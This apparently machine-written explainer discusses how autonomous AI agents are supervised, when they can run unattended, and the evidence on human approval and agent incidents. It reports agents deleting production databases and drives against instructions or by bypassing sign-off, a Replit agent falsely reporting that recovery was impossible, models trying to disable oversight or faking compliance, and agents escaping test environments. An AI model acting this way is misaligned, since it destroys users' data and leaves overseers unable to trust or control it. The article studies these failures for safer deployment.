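# Fully autonomous AI agents: where they can run unsupervised, and how goal misalignment and feedback loops make them fail

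## What it means for an AI agent to be fully autonomous

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action. It is fully autonomous when nobody approves its actions beforehand or watches closely enough to stop one before it takes effect. Some machines have long acted unattended; *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry by the Bavarian research institute bidt, gives fire alarms and airbags as examples. Newer systems take on tasks too varied for anyone to program the right response to every situation in advance, so even their developers cannot always predict what they will do. Since late 2024, companies have marketed agents that run on large language models, and these agents now write code, send emails and spend money. People most often propose full autonomy for simulated environments, where mistakes have no effect outside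 the computer, and for trading bots, which act faster than anyone could approve their trades.

### Where a person can stand in the cycle

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, describes an agent's work as a loop. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into three parts: an observation of the environment, a policy, or rule, that turns the observation into an input, and the input itself, which acts on the system.

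The owner of a small grocery might have an agent buy the stock. Each evening the agent reads the till records and the shelf count and estimates the next day's sales. It then decides how much to order, such as twelve crates of milk instead of ten, and sends the order to the wholesaler. The next evening's till records partly reflect what it ordered the night before, and the agent uses them to decide on the next order.

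The owner could approve each order before it goes out, which is called having a human in the loop. If each order instead appears on her screen at eight and goes out at nine unless she cancels it, she is a human on the loop. She could also let the orders go out and read a summary on Friday, or pay no attention until the cold room is full. The agent is fully autonomous in the last two cases, because Friday's summary may lead her to change next week's orders but comes too late to stop Tuesday's milk order.

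Watching an agent counts as supervision only if the owner can see an action coming early enough to notice and object before it takes effect. If the wholesaler confirms an order within a second and the confirmation binds the shop, an owner who watches the screen all evening is only reading reports of orders she can no longer stop. Requiring her approval doesn't provide supervision either if she presses the button without reading.

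The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses nearly the same divisions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces its four levels. At the lowest level, the system only recommends and a person acts (the owner phones the wholesaler herself). The next three levels are human in the loop, human on the loop, and human out of the loop.

### Three scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed finer scales, which do not all measure the same thing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. It illustrates the levels by describing how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, would handle the same request at each level. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

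As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent offers search queries or code completions along the way. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan the agent drafted, splits the tasks with it and can take over any of its work. As a consultant, the user gives direction when the agent asks for it, and can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control directly. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which in the sketch means login screens, a missing access key and the format of the final report. As an observer, the user gets a finished report, an activity log and an emergency off-switch, but cannot steer the agent.

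That off-switch does not by itself make an agent supervised, because it stops activity only from the moment somebody uses it and does nothing about an order already sent. To be on the loop, an observer has to follow the log live, with time to act on it, rather than read it at the end of the week. The top level of this scale therefore includes both supervised and unsupervised agents, which is the distinction that matters most to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone.

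In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measure autonomy by how much of the program's flow the model controls, rather than by looking at the user. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches that a developer wrote, chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build agents at this level because an agent that writes its own code can create breaches that developers did not foresee. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can block it from contacting outsiders.

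The scale measures an agent's reach, which matters a good deal to the damage it can do, but not whether anybody is there to prevent that damage. If the shop's agent can only read stock and place orders, it is a level-four agent, even if the owner leaves it alone for a year. A coding agent whose user reads every command before it runs fits the description of level five, although Mitchell and colleagues elsewhere add the words "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude some such agents.

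*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, gives every system one score for capability and another for allowed autonomy. The capability score runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, through C3, which completes tasks that people define, and C4, which plans its own way to a goal, to C5, which could run a whole operation. The allowed-autonomy score, A1 to A5, records what the organisation lets the system do, with a nickname for the human role at each level: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on, mind off. Reviewers choose an autonomy level no higher than the system's capability level, based on the risk, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who will answer for them.

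Two systems in use at the company have less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because an unchecked job that reloads missing data can corrupt downstream systems. The other helps engineers who face some 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself (C3) but only advises (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. These cases show that a working organisation can separate what a system is able to do from what it is allowed to do, as it does with an employee who is able to sign a contract but has no authority to. Two cases from one firm cannot show that the levels were well chosen.

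| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls | Zheng and colleagues: what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Nothing in the program's flow | Carry out tasks, calling the agent for each (A1) |
| 2 | Collaborator | Which branch the program takes | Give instructions and act on the advice (A2) |
| 3 | Consultant | Which tool to call, with what inputs | Supervise multi-step work (A3) |
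| 4 | Approver | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Set goals and constraints (A4) |
| 5 | Observer | New code, which it writes and runs | Set policies (A5) |

The same level number can mean different amounts of supervision on different scales. An agent with an approver still asks before taking a consequential action, while at A4 nobody approves individual actions, even irreversible ones, and people only stand by to handle exceptions. An A4 agent is therefore fully autonomous in the sense given at the start, even though A4 is one step below the top of its scale.

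### Whether full autonomy includes choosing one's own goals

Definitions of full autonomy differ most over goals. Adewumi and colleagues use three levels that Zeigler proposed in 1990: a system achieves objectives that others set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They consider an AI fully autonomous only if it reaches the third level and operates without responsible human oversight. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) similarly reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. It uses "automated" for a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a shop agent that orders milk unattended for a year is automated but not autonomous.

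Under other definitions, the system is given its goal. bidt observes that the ISO/IEC wording contradicts the definition from acatech, the German academy of engineering, in which an autonomous system reaches a predetermined goal without human control or detailed programming. It also contradicts the definition for unmanned vehicles from NIST, the US standards institute, in which human operators or another system assign the goals. Even at A5, with minds off, people at ExxonMobil would write the policies and boundaries before the agent started.

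Some writers dissolve the dispute by using two scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose work Lassiter and Bent summarise, define full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and put the ability to generate new goals at the top of a separate scale of goal complexity. The OECD does something similar with two words. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the organisation's 2026 paper, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and agency is the capacity to form goals and reason about them over the long term. A thermostat has some of the former and none of the latter. (Feng and colleagues also separate the two words, but by "agency" they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends on the tools an agent has. An agent with nothing but a calculator, running all day in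 the background, is low in agency and high in autonomy.)

Whether fully autonomous AI agents are already in operation depends on the definition. Lassiter and Bent write that they are not, which can be true only if full autonomy requires more than the absence of a supervisor. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on almost a million actions that agents took through the company's models. In 73% of them, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper bound. The other 27% had no visible human involvement, though some were probably tests, and customers may have reviewed others where Anthropic could not see.

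From here on, "fully autonomous" describes only how an agent is supervised. An agent is fully autonomous if nobody can stop an action before it takes effect, even if people set its goal, as the grocer did. Anyone can check this by looking at who receives the draft order and how long they have to cancel it. It is much harder to settle whether a goal is the agent's "own", and bidt doubts how far that idea applies to a system built for a purpose. The narrower meaning also fits the grocer's concern about losses, since forty unwanted crates of milk cost the same whoever chose the goal.

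### A property of the deployment

Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment, which includes the model and the software, permissions and people around it. The grocer can move her agent from human in the loop to full autonomy by changing one setting from "save as draft" to "send", without changing the model. Feng and colleagues make the same point by keeping the model, tools and environment constant across their five levels. Zheng and colleagues note that their company could run the data-repair system at A2 instead of A3 without reassessing what the system can do.

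The components that make an AI agent autonomous are fairly mundane. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an article on AI regulation, lists system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), permissions to use outside services, sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed-off area) and orchestration code (ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly). *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the research organisation GovAI, scores autonomy from the orchestration code without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but it misses how a user and an agent interact in practice.

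Human oversight of an agent can change a great deal as users gain experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent, from approving actions to watching, or in the terms used above, from in the loop to on the loop. Over roughly the same months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth didn't jump when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

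An agent's autonomy also depends on its model. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and a model without that habit would run further unsupervised under identical settings. A weak model also limits how much autonomy is useful. Feng and colleagues propose a test that measures autonomy by how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, the user helps a little more in each round, and the agent's level is the one at which it first passes. An agent that passes alone would score five even if its owner approves every order, so the test measures the autonomy an agent is capable of, which may be more than its deployment allows. Finding the actual level requires examining the deployment, and doing so again whenever someone adds a tool or removes an approval step.

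### Four terms for what goes wrong

Goal misalignment is a difference between what an agent pursues and what the people who deployed it want. For example, a taxi driver paid by the mile may take a longer route to increase the fare, when the passenger just wants to reach the destination.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, but marks become a less accurate measure of it once teachers spend the year drilling old papers.

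In a feedback loop, an agent's output changes the information that it or another agent acts on next. Similarly, a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound and sends it through again. The loop gain, the factor by which each trip multiplies the sound, determines whether the result is a faint echo or a howl.

An agent or group of agents shows emergent behaviour when it does something that nobody specified and that is hard to predict from its parts. For example, when each driver on a busy motorway brakes slightly harder than the car in front, traffic a mile back can come to a standstill without an accident.

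## Deciding whether a task can run without supervision

Leaving an agent unsupervised saves the effort of checking its work but lets through mistakes that checking would have caught. Whether the savings outweigh the mistakes depends on the task, and an owner can get a fair idea beforehand by asking five questions. Can anyone undo the action? Is there a limit on the worst loss? Does the agent get prompt, accurate feedback on whether it succeeded? Does it act faster than a person can review? Can the harm reach outsiders?

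### The five questions

Being able to undo an action matters most when nobody checks it first. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues advise that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they approve beforehand. The grocer's Friday summary can still help if the wholesaler takes back unopened crates, but not if the agent has emailed the wrong prices to every customer. The mistake must also leave the means of undoing it intact. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of reported incidents, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a Google coding agent that set out to clear one project's cache and deleted the user's whole drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

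A cap on losses has to come from outside the agent. If the grocer puts $500 on a prepaid card, the agent can't spend more than that, even if it misreads her instructions about the budget. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. A prepaid card holding only a week's grocery money would have prevented that purchase.

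The signal of success should be accurate and arrive soon enough to stop a run of mistakes. A grocer's till records show within a day whether the milk sold, but they don't show that a customer found no bread and now shops elsewhere. Software failures can be just as hard to notice. An agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

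A person can supervise an agent only if it acts slowly enough for them to intervene. A coding agent running in the program Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds. Someone watching the screen would probably not have had time to stop it.

An agent can harm people who never agreed to the risk. The grocer can choose to risk the money she spends on milk, but another agent in the collection harmed someone who had no such choice. While exploring a gym's booking system, it removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. That member had no dealings with the agent or its user.

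One bad answer does not necessarily rule out running a task unsupervised. An agent's speed does little harm if somebody can reverse everything it does, and being unable to reverse a mistake matters little if the mistake costs $3. The combination to avoid is an irreversible action whose potential loss has no cap and falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

### Four tasks compared

| Task | Can anyone undo it? | Does anything cap the loss? | Is the signal prompt and true? | Too fast to review? | Can harm reach outsiders? |
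|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a simulated game | Yes, by restarting | Yes, the computing bill | Prompt, though the score may reward the wrong thing | Yes | No, if the program is sealed off |
| Trading | No, a reverse trade happens at a new price | Only if the account limits borrowing and positions | Prompt, but luck distorts it | Often | Yes, through market prices |
| Driving a taxi in a mapped area | No, if it hits someone | No | Prompt for a trip, slow for rare crashes | Yes | Yes, anyone on the street |
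| Writing to a live company database | Only from backups the agent cannot reach | No | The agent's own reports may be false | Yes | Yes, anyone whose records it holds |

The game is the easy case. The trading bot is harder than it looks because its owner can know the exact balance and still lose everything in one morning, as Knight Capital, an American broker, nearly did in 2012.

The driverless taxi does badly on four of the five questions, yet companies run such taxis with nobody at the wheel. Because its mistakes can do great harm, its defenders have to show that serious ones are rare, and rarer than a human driver's on the same streets. Keeping the taxi to a mapped area limits the conditions it will meet, so test drives are better evidence of how it will do on later trips. Shavit and colleagues note that self-driving cars have arrived significantly more slowly because it is hard to judge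 how reliable they are in unanticipated conditions.

A human supervisor in the driver's seat is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. One Tesla driver had used Autopilot for months without trouble before a fatal crash in 2016. On that 41-minute trip, he had Autopilot engaged for 37 minutes and his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

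The database case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the agent had the access it needed to delete the database, so the approval requirement depended entirely on the agent following its instructions.

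It also gave Lemkin a false report that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. (An OECD incident entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss. Its summary is AI-generated, and Nolan, who also had comments from Lemkin, is the better source.) An owner who relies on an agent's account of its own mistakes may give up on recoverable data.

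Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the most instructive of these measures because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete production data, even if it behaves no better than before.

### The cost of errors and the cost of review

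Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. If each of those ten errors costs $20, the owner loses $200 a day. If reviewers earning $60 an hour spent one minute on each action, review would cost $1 an action, or $10,000 a day, and would occupy about 21 people for eight hours. Reviewing every action would therefore not be worth the cost.

If each error costs $50,000, the same agent at the same error rate loses $500,000 a day, and review would cost far less than the errors. If reviewers catch every error, review breaks even when the cost of an error equals the cost of reviewing one action divided by the chance that the action is wrong. Here that is $1 divided by 0.001, or $1,000 per error.

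This calculation treats errors as independent. If they are, the agent makes between 4 and 16 errors on about 96% of days, and the owner can budget for them. But suppose the agent makes no errors except on the one day in a thousand when the wholesaler changes its product codes, and gets every action wrong that day. The long-run average is still ten errors a day, but 10,000 now happen at once. At $20 each, they cost $200,000 in one day, which could close a shop that could easily absorb losses of $200 a day.

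Rare errors can also add up when the actions are steps in one long task, as Shavit and colleagues warn. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, a 100-step task goes wrong about 10% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 63% of the time, unless something corrects the errors along the way.

The owner must also know the largest possible loss. Suppose an agent makes ten errors a day, and nearly all of them cost $20 but one in 10,000 costs $5 million. The $20 errors cost about $200 a day. The rare error adds an average of $5,000 a day, but the owner would wait nearly three years, on average, to see the first one. She could learn almost nothing about it from a good six-month record. A hard limit, meaning a cap that software outside the agent enforces, is more useful here than a better estimate.

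Finally, the sum assumes that reviewers catch errors.

### How well human approval works

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests that assumption most directly. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with its programming agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate classifier that automatically reviews each action stopped 89% of the same commands.

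Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it would stop asking most users for approval by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Still, the results fit what happens in real work, where users approve 97% of permission requests and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

People did much better in an experiment in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the review to a model, and a third wrote standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending or publishing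 information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with standing rules stopped about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Their rules mostly postponed the decision, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

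People who approved each action caught roughly 60% of the bad ones in Yan's experiment and 14% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants reviewed 18 plain-language requests, more than a third of them bad, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many technical ones. Reviewing an agent that errs once in a thousand actions is much more like the testers' task, or harder.

A catch rate of 13.6% raises the break-even point in the invented example from $1,000 an error to about $7,350. At $50,000 an error, review is still worthwhile because it prevents $68,000 of losses for $10,000, but the errors it misses cost the owner $432,000 a day. Even with the automated check, she would lose $55,000 a day. No sensible owner would run the agent with either check, and she would do better to remove its ability to make $50,000 mistakes.

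Approval requests can fail as a safeguard when they are too frequent or tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests a session, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. A request to run a setup script, for instance, shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that steady approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, which interviewers and survey-takers may mistake for growing trust. It proposes that each request show whether the user could recover from the action.

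Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that arises only when actions are combined. An agent might ask to copy customer records into a spreadsheet, then ask to share a folder with a supplier. Each request is reasonable by itself, but if the spreadsheet is in that folder, approving both gives the supplier the customer records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such combinations, and proposes showing the reviewer what the actions would do together.

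There is some evidence that people examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they dislike its style, so the gap doesn't prove they catch more dangers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The dispute over banning full autonomy

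Mitchell and colleagues would keep semi-autonomous agents but rule out fully autonomous ones. They argue that the language models inside agents produce false and inconsistent output. As a model controls more steps, its errors cascade, and operations that are safe on their own can combine into something harmful. Human-made guardrails cover only what people foresaw, which is a particular weakness when agents write their own code. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. They also find no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these harms.

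In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The premises about errors and guardrails are plausible, and the Replit and PocketOS cases illustrate them. But the claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on a conceptual review of 14 values, such as privacy and safety, not on measured failure rates. The claim of no clear benefit is the weakest, because the same review finds that agents can become more helpful, efficient and relevant to their users as autonomy rises. Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that an agent with one level less autonomy keeps most of those gains.

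Adewumi and colleagues put more weight on goals. They argue that an AI system can replace the goal people gave it, which could be disastrous for humanity. They cite experiments in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable oversight. Training does not reliably prevent goal replacement, because a model may learn to score well in unintended ways, comply selectively to avoid being modified, or leave things out of its stated reasoning. Companies' safety measures reduce these problems but do not eliminate them, so responsible people must oversee the system. Adewumi and colleagues give no date when this oversight could end.

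They also cite bias, security, job losses and blind trust, and note that AI incidents reported in the press rose from below 100 to over 600 after February 2023. Use of AI rose steeply over the same period, so the increase does not show that any given system became more dangerous.

Strictly read, neither ban covers the grocer's agent, which writes no code and sets no goals of its own. But the reasoning behind the bans still applies, because even an agent that only orders milk can compound its errors, and people can come to trust it too much. Critics have three main replies.

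One is that human approval becomes mere routine over time, as the testers' results suggest. Adewumi and colleagues partly concede this when they warn of blind trust, because people who accept an agent's decisions uncritically will oversee it poorly. Their advice to require "responsible" oversight and let each use case determine its form is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether good enough oversight exists for a given task.

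Another reply is that people are too slow to supervise agents. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of worth. That may be true, but a person still can't approve a trade in a hundredth of a second. A better answer would be that agents shouldn't be given a task that is too fast to supervise when nobody can cap the losses.

The strongest reply is that risk depends on the setting as well as the level of autonomy. A coding agent at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale is unlikely to destroy more than an afternoon's work if it runs on a computer with no network connection and no valuable files. A program that only chooses between "admit" and "send home" in an emergency department is near the bottom of the scale, but it can kill someone. A ban based on level would forbid the coding agent and allow the emergency department program.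 The case for keeping people in control is much stronger for actions like a missile launch, where all five questions have bad answers, than for agents in general.

### The record of 695 incidents

If autonomy itself made agents fail more, records of past failures might show it. Wang and colleagues started from 3,754 entries in two public collections of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the source reports and excluded 255 cases in which the system was not an agent, no failure occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 cases.

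Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these, chosen at random, and grouped the descriptions into 12 failure modes over more than 16 rounds of revision. They also coded each incident's autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, or high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. As a check, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

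They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. All 12 modes occurred in both groups, and one incident could count under several modes.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Users could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
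| Users could not pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
| The agent went beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifted over time | 43 | 13 |
| Old permissions carried over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
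| The user came to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

These numbers can't be read as failure rates because nobody knows how many times people used agents at each level without incident. The counts are skewed because severe failures, consumer products and stories in English attract reporters, while companies rarely disclose the agent mistakes they catch. The search also missed cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the entries it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. That suggests roughly 230 omissions in all, but the 23 they found fit the existing modes.

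The finding that every mode occurs at both levels of autonomy also needs care. The researchers built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. High-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The "high" group also mixes agents whose users approved a plan with agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards.

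Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure but not whether a deployment produces one. Their cases support the claim about form well. An agent that exceeds its request might alter a user's photograph in ways she didn't want at low autonomy, and spend her money at high autonomy. The data don't establish the other claim, because without failure rates nobody can tell whether closer supervision would have made the failures rarer.

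In 54 of 60 high-autonomy cases, people saw the problem too late to stop it, which is the most useful figure for someone choosing a level of autonomy. Stop commands can also fail. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw delete messages from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

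### Supervised delegation

Supervised delegation falls between approving every action and leaving the agent alone. A person gives the agent a bounded task, the agent chooses the steps, and people keep evaluating its work and adjusting the bounds. The agent does nothing outside the task, even if it would be helpful. The drawback is that the grocer's agent would pass up a bargain on a freezer that she would gladly have bought. But the restriction also avoids unwanted actions. A journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs discovered that it had bought a dozen for about $31, whereas an agent with permission only to search would have returned a list.

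A prompt alone is not enough to enforce the bounds. Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition in a prompt is one request among others, which is how the Replit freeze failed. Even a control enforced outside the prompt can fail if the agent acts with someone else's permissions. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes. It deleted and recreated the environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

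*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It describes firmer bounds in the form of an "assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. The contract specifies which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must gather, which independent checks it must pass, how much it may do, and how to reverse its changes. In the survey's running example, a service slows down after a software update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few well-chosen queries on the logs and other monitoring data, and may then propose returning to the earlier version. Before the change takes effect, separate software checks it against company policy and tries it on a small part of the system, with automatic reversal if things get worse.

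Under such an arrangement, the agent can be fully autonomous for some actions and not for others. Suppose that, in the invented example, only 100 of the 10,000 daily actions could cause a $50,000 loss, and errors in the rest cost $20 each. The expected loss falls to about $5,200 a day, nearly all of it from those 100 actions. Reviewing only those actions costs $100 a day. This would prevent $250 in expected daily losses if reviewers caught only 5% of errors, and $3,000 if they caught 60%, which is more likely when they have 100 decisions to review instead of 10,000. For the actions nobody reviews, Shavit and colleagues suggest also setting a time limit, after which the agent stops until a person has checked its work and renewed its permission.

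Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for agents that work within such bounds to read information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or act in a closed loop. An owner who wants an agent to write to a live system therefore has little published evidence to rely on and has to gather her own, starting with a copy of the system and reversible actions.

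## Running agents freely in simulated environments

A simulation is the easiest place to leave an agent alone, because the agent can't affect anything outside the program. The grocer could build one from a year of till records. Her agent would order stock each simulated evening, invented customers would buy it the next morning, and a whole year would take an afternoon to run. If the agent ordered forty crates of milk too many, she would lose no money.

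She can also restore the shop to the evening before a bad order, change one instruction and see what happens. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each sent an agent to trade a book they wanted to give away. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which let it separate their effects in a way that a single round of real swaps could not have. It found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

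The program can record every order and the information the agent had at the time. It can also produce rare conditions on demand. The grocer might wait ten years for a week when snow stops the wholesaler's lorries, but she can put one in every simulated month. In some runs, agents may find strategies nobody planned, as they did in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

Approving each order would prevent no real loss. At one minute per order, she would need about three years of full-time work to approve the orders from a thousand simulated years.

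### How a simulated market works

Central banks want to use simulations to study AI investors. On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which agents built on language models decide how to divide money among investments. Researchers will compare these agents with simulated portfolio managers that follow fixed rules. The concern is that many firms will rely on the same few models and so make the same decisions at the same time.

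BIS's poster for the project also lists experiments on behaviour under stress and on interventions that might change it. The partners are considering whether markets need safeguards such as an automatic pause in trading or an emergency stop, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), a Chinese-language report of a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. BIS plans to deliver a proof of concept and a report, but searches in early December 2026 found no results from the project. In October the Bank of England was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

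*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Like many markets, it uses an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. The program repeatedly picks a trader at random and lets it post an offer.

Suppose the best offer to buy is $1.80 and the best offer to sell is $2.10. A new bid of $1.90 becomes the best offer to buy. A bid of $1.70 has no effect, because somebody already offers more. A bid of $2.10 or higher buys the good at once for $2.10, and the buyer and seller both leave until the next round.

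A simulation can also calculate the price from a formula. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this one:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of traders

The number δ sets how strongly trading moves the price. If there are 50 traders, δ is 0.5, and 100 more shares are bought than sold, the price rises by 1. A higher δ imitates a market in which modest orders move the price a lot. The agents trade alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. A market maker always offers both to buy and to sell, at prices 0.5% apart.

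The researchers set the asset's true value, so they can change it at any time. Ross and colleagues raised it from 100 to 120 a third of the way through a 100-round run, cut it to 90 two-thirds of the way through, and measured how closely the price followed. In other runs, they gave every agent misleading commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, to see whether they would all make the same mistake, a test that would be irresponsible in a market that holds people's savings.

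### Keeping the simulation sealed

Leaving the agent alone is justified only if its actions stay inside the program. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls economies of AI agents "permeable" or "impermeable" depending on how separate they are from the human economy. A simulation needs to be impermeable. If the grocer's simulated shop still holds the password to her real wholesaler account, the agent could buy real milk during a test.

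Even specialists have failed to keep agents inside test environments. In the summer of 2026, agents under evaluation reached real systems, according to *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI safety lab and OpenAI disclosed such cases on the same day. A firm with less experience of testing agents has little reason to assume that its simulation is more secure.

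Laboratories moved quickly to lock down their tests, but Verma argues that the laboratories' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do. A simulation's log may cover only what happens inside it, so the grocer should check her bank statement and the wholesaler's list of real orders to find out whether the agent had any effect outside the simulation.

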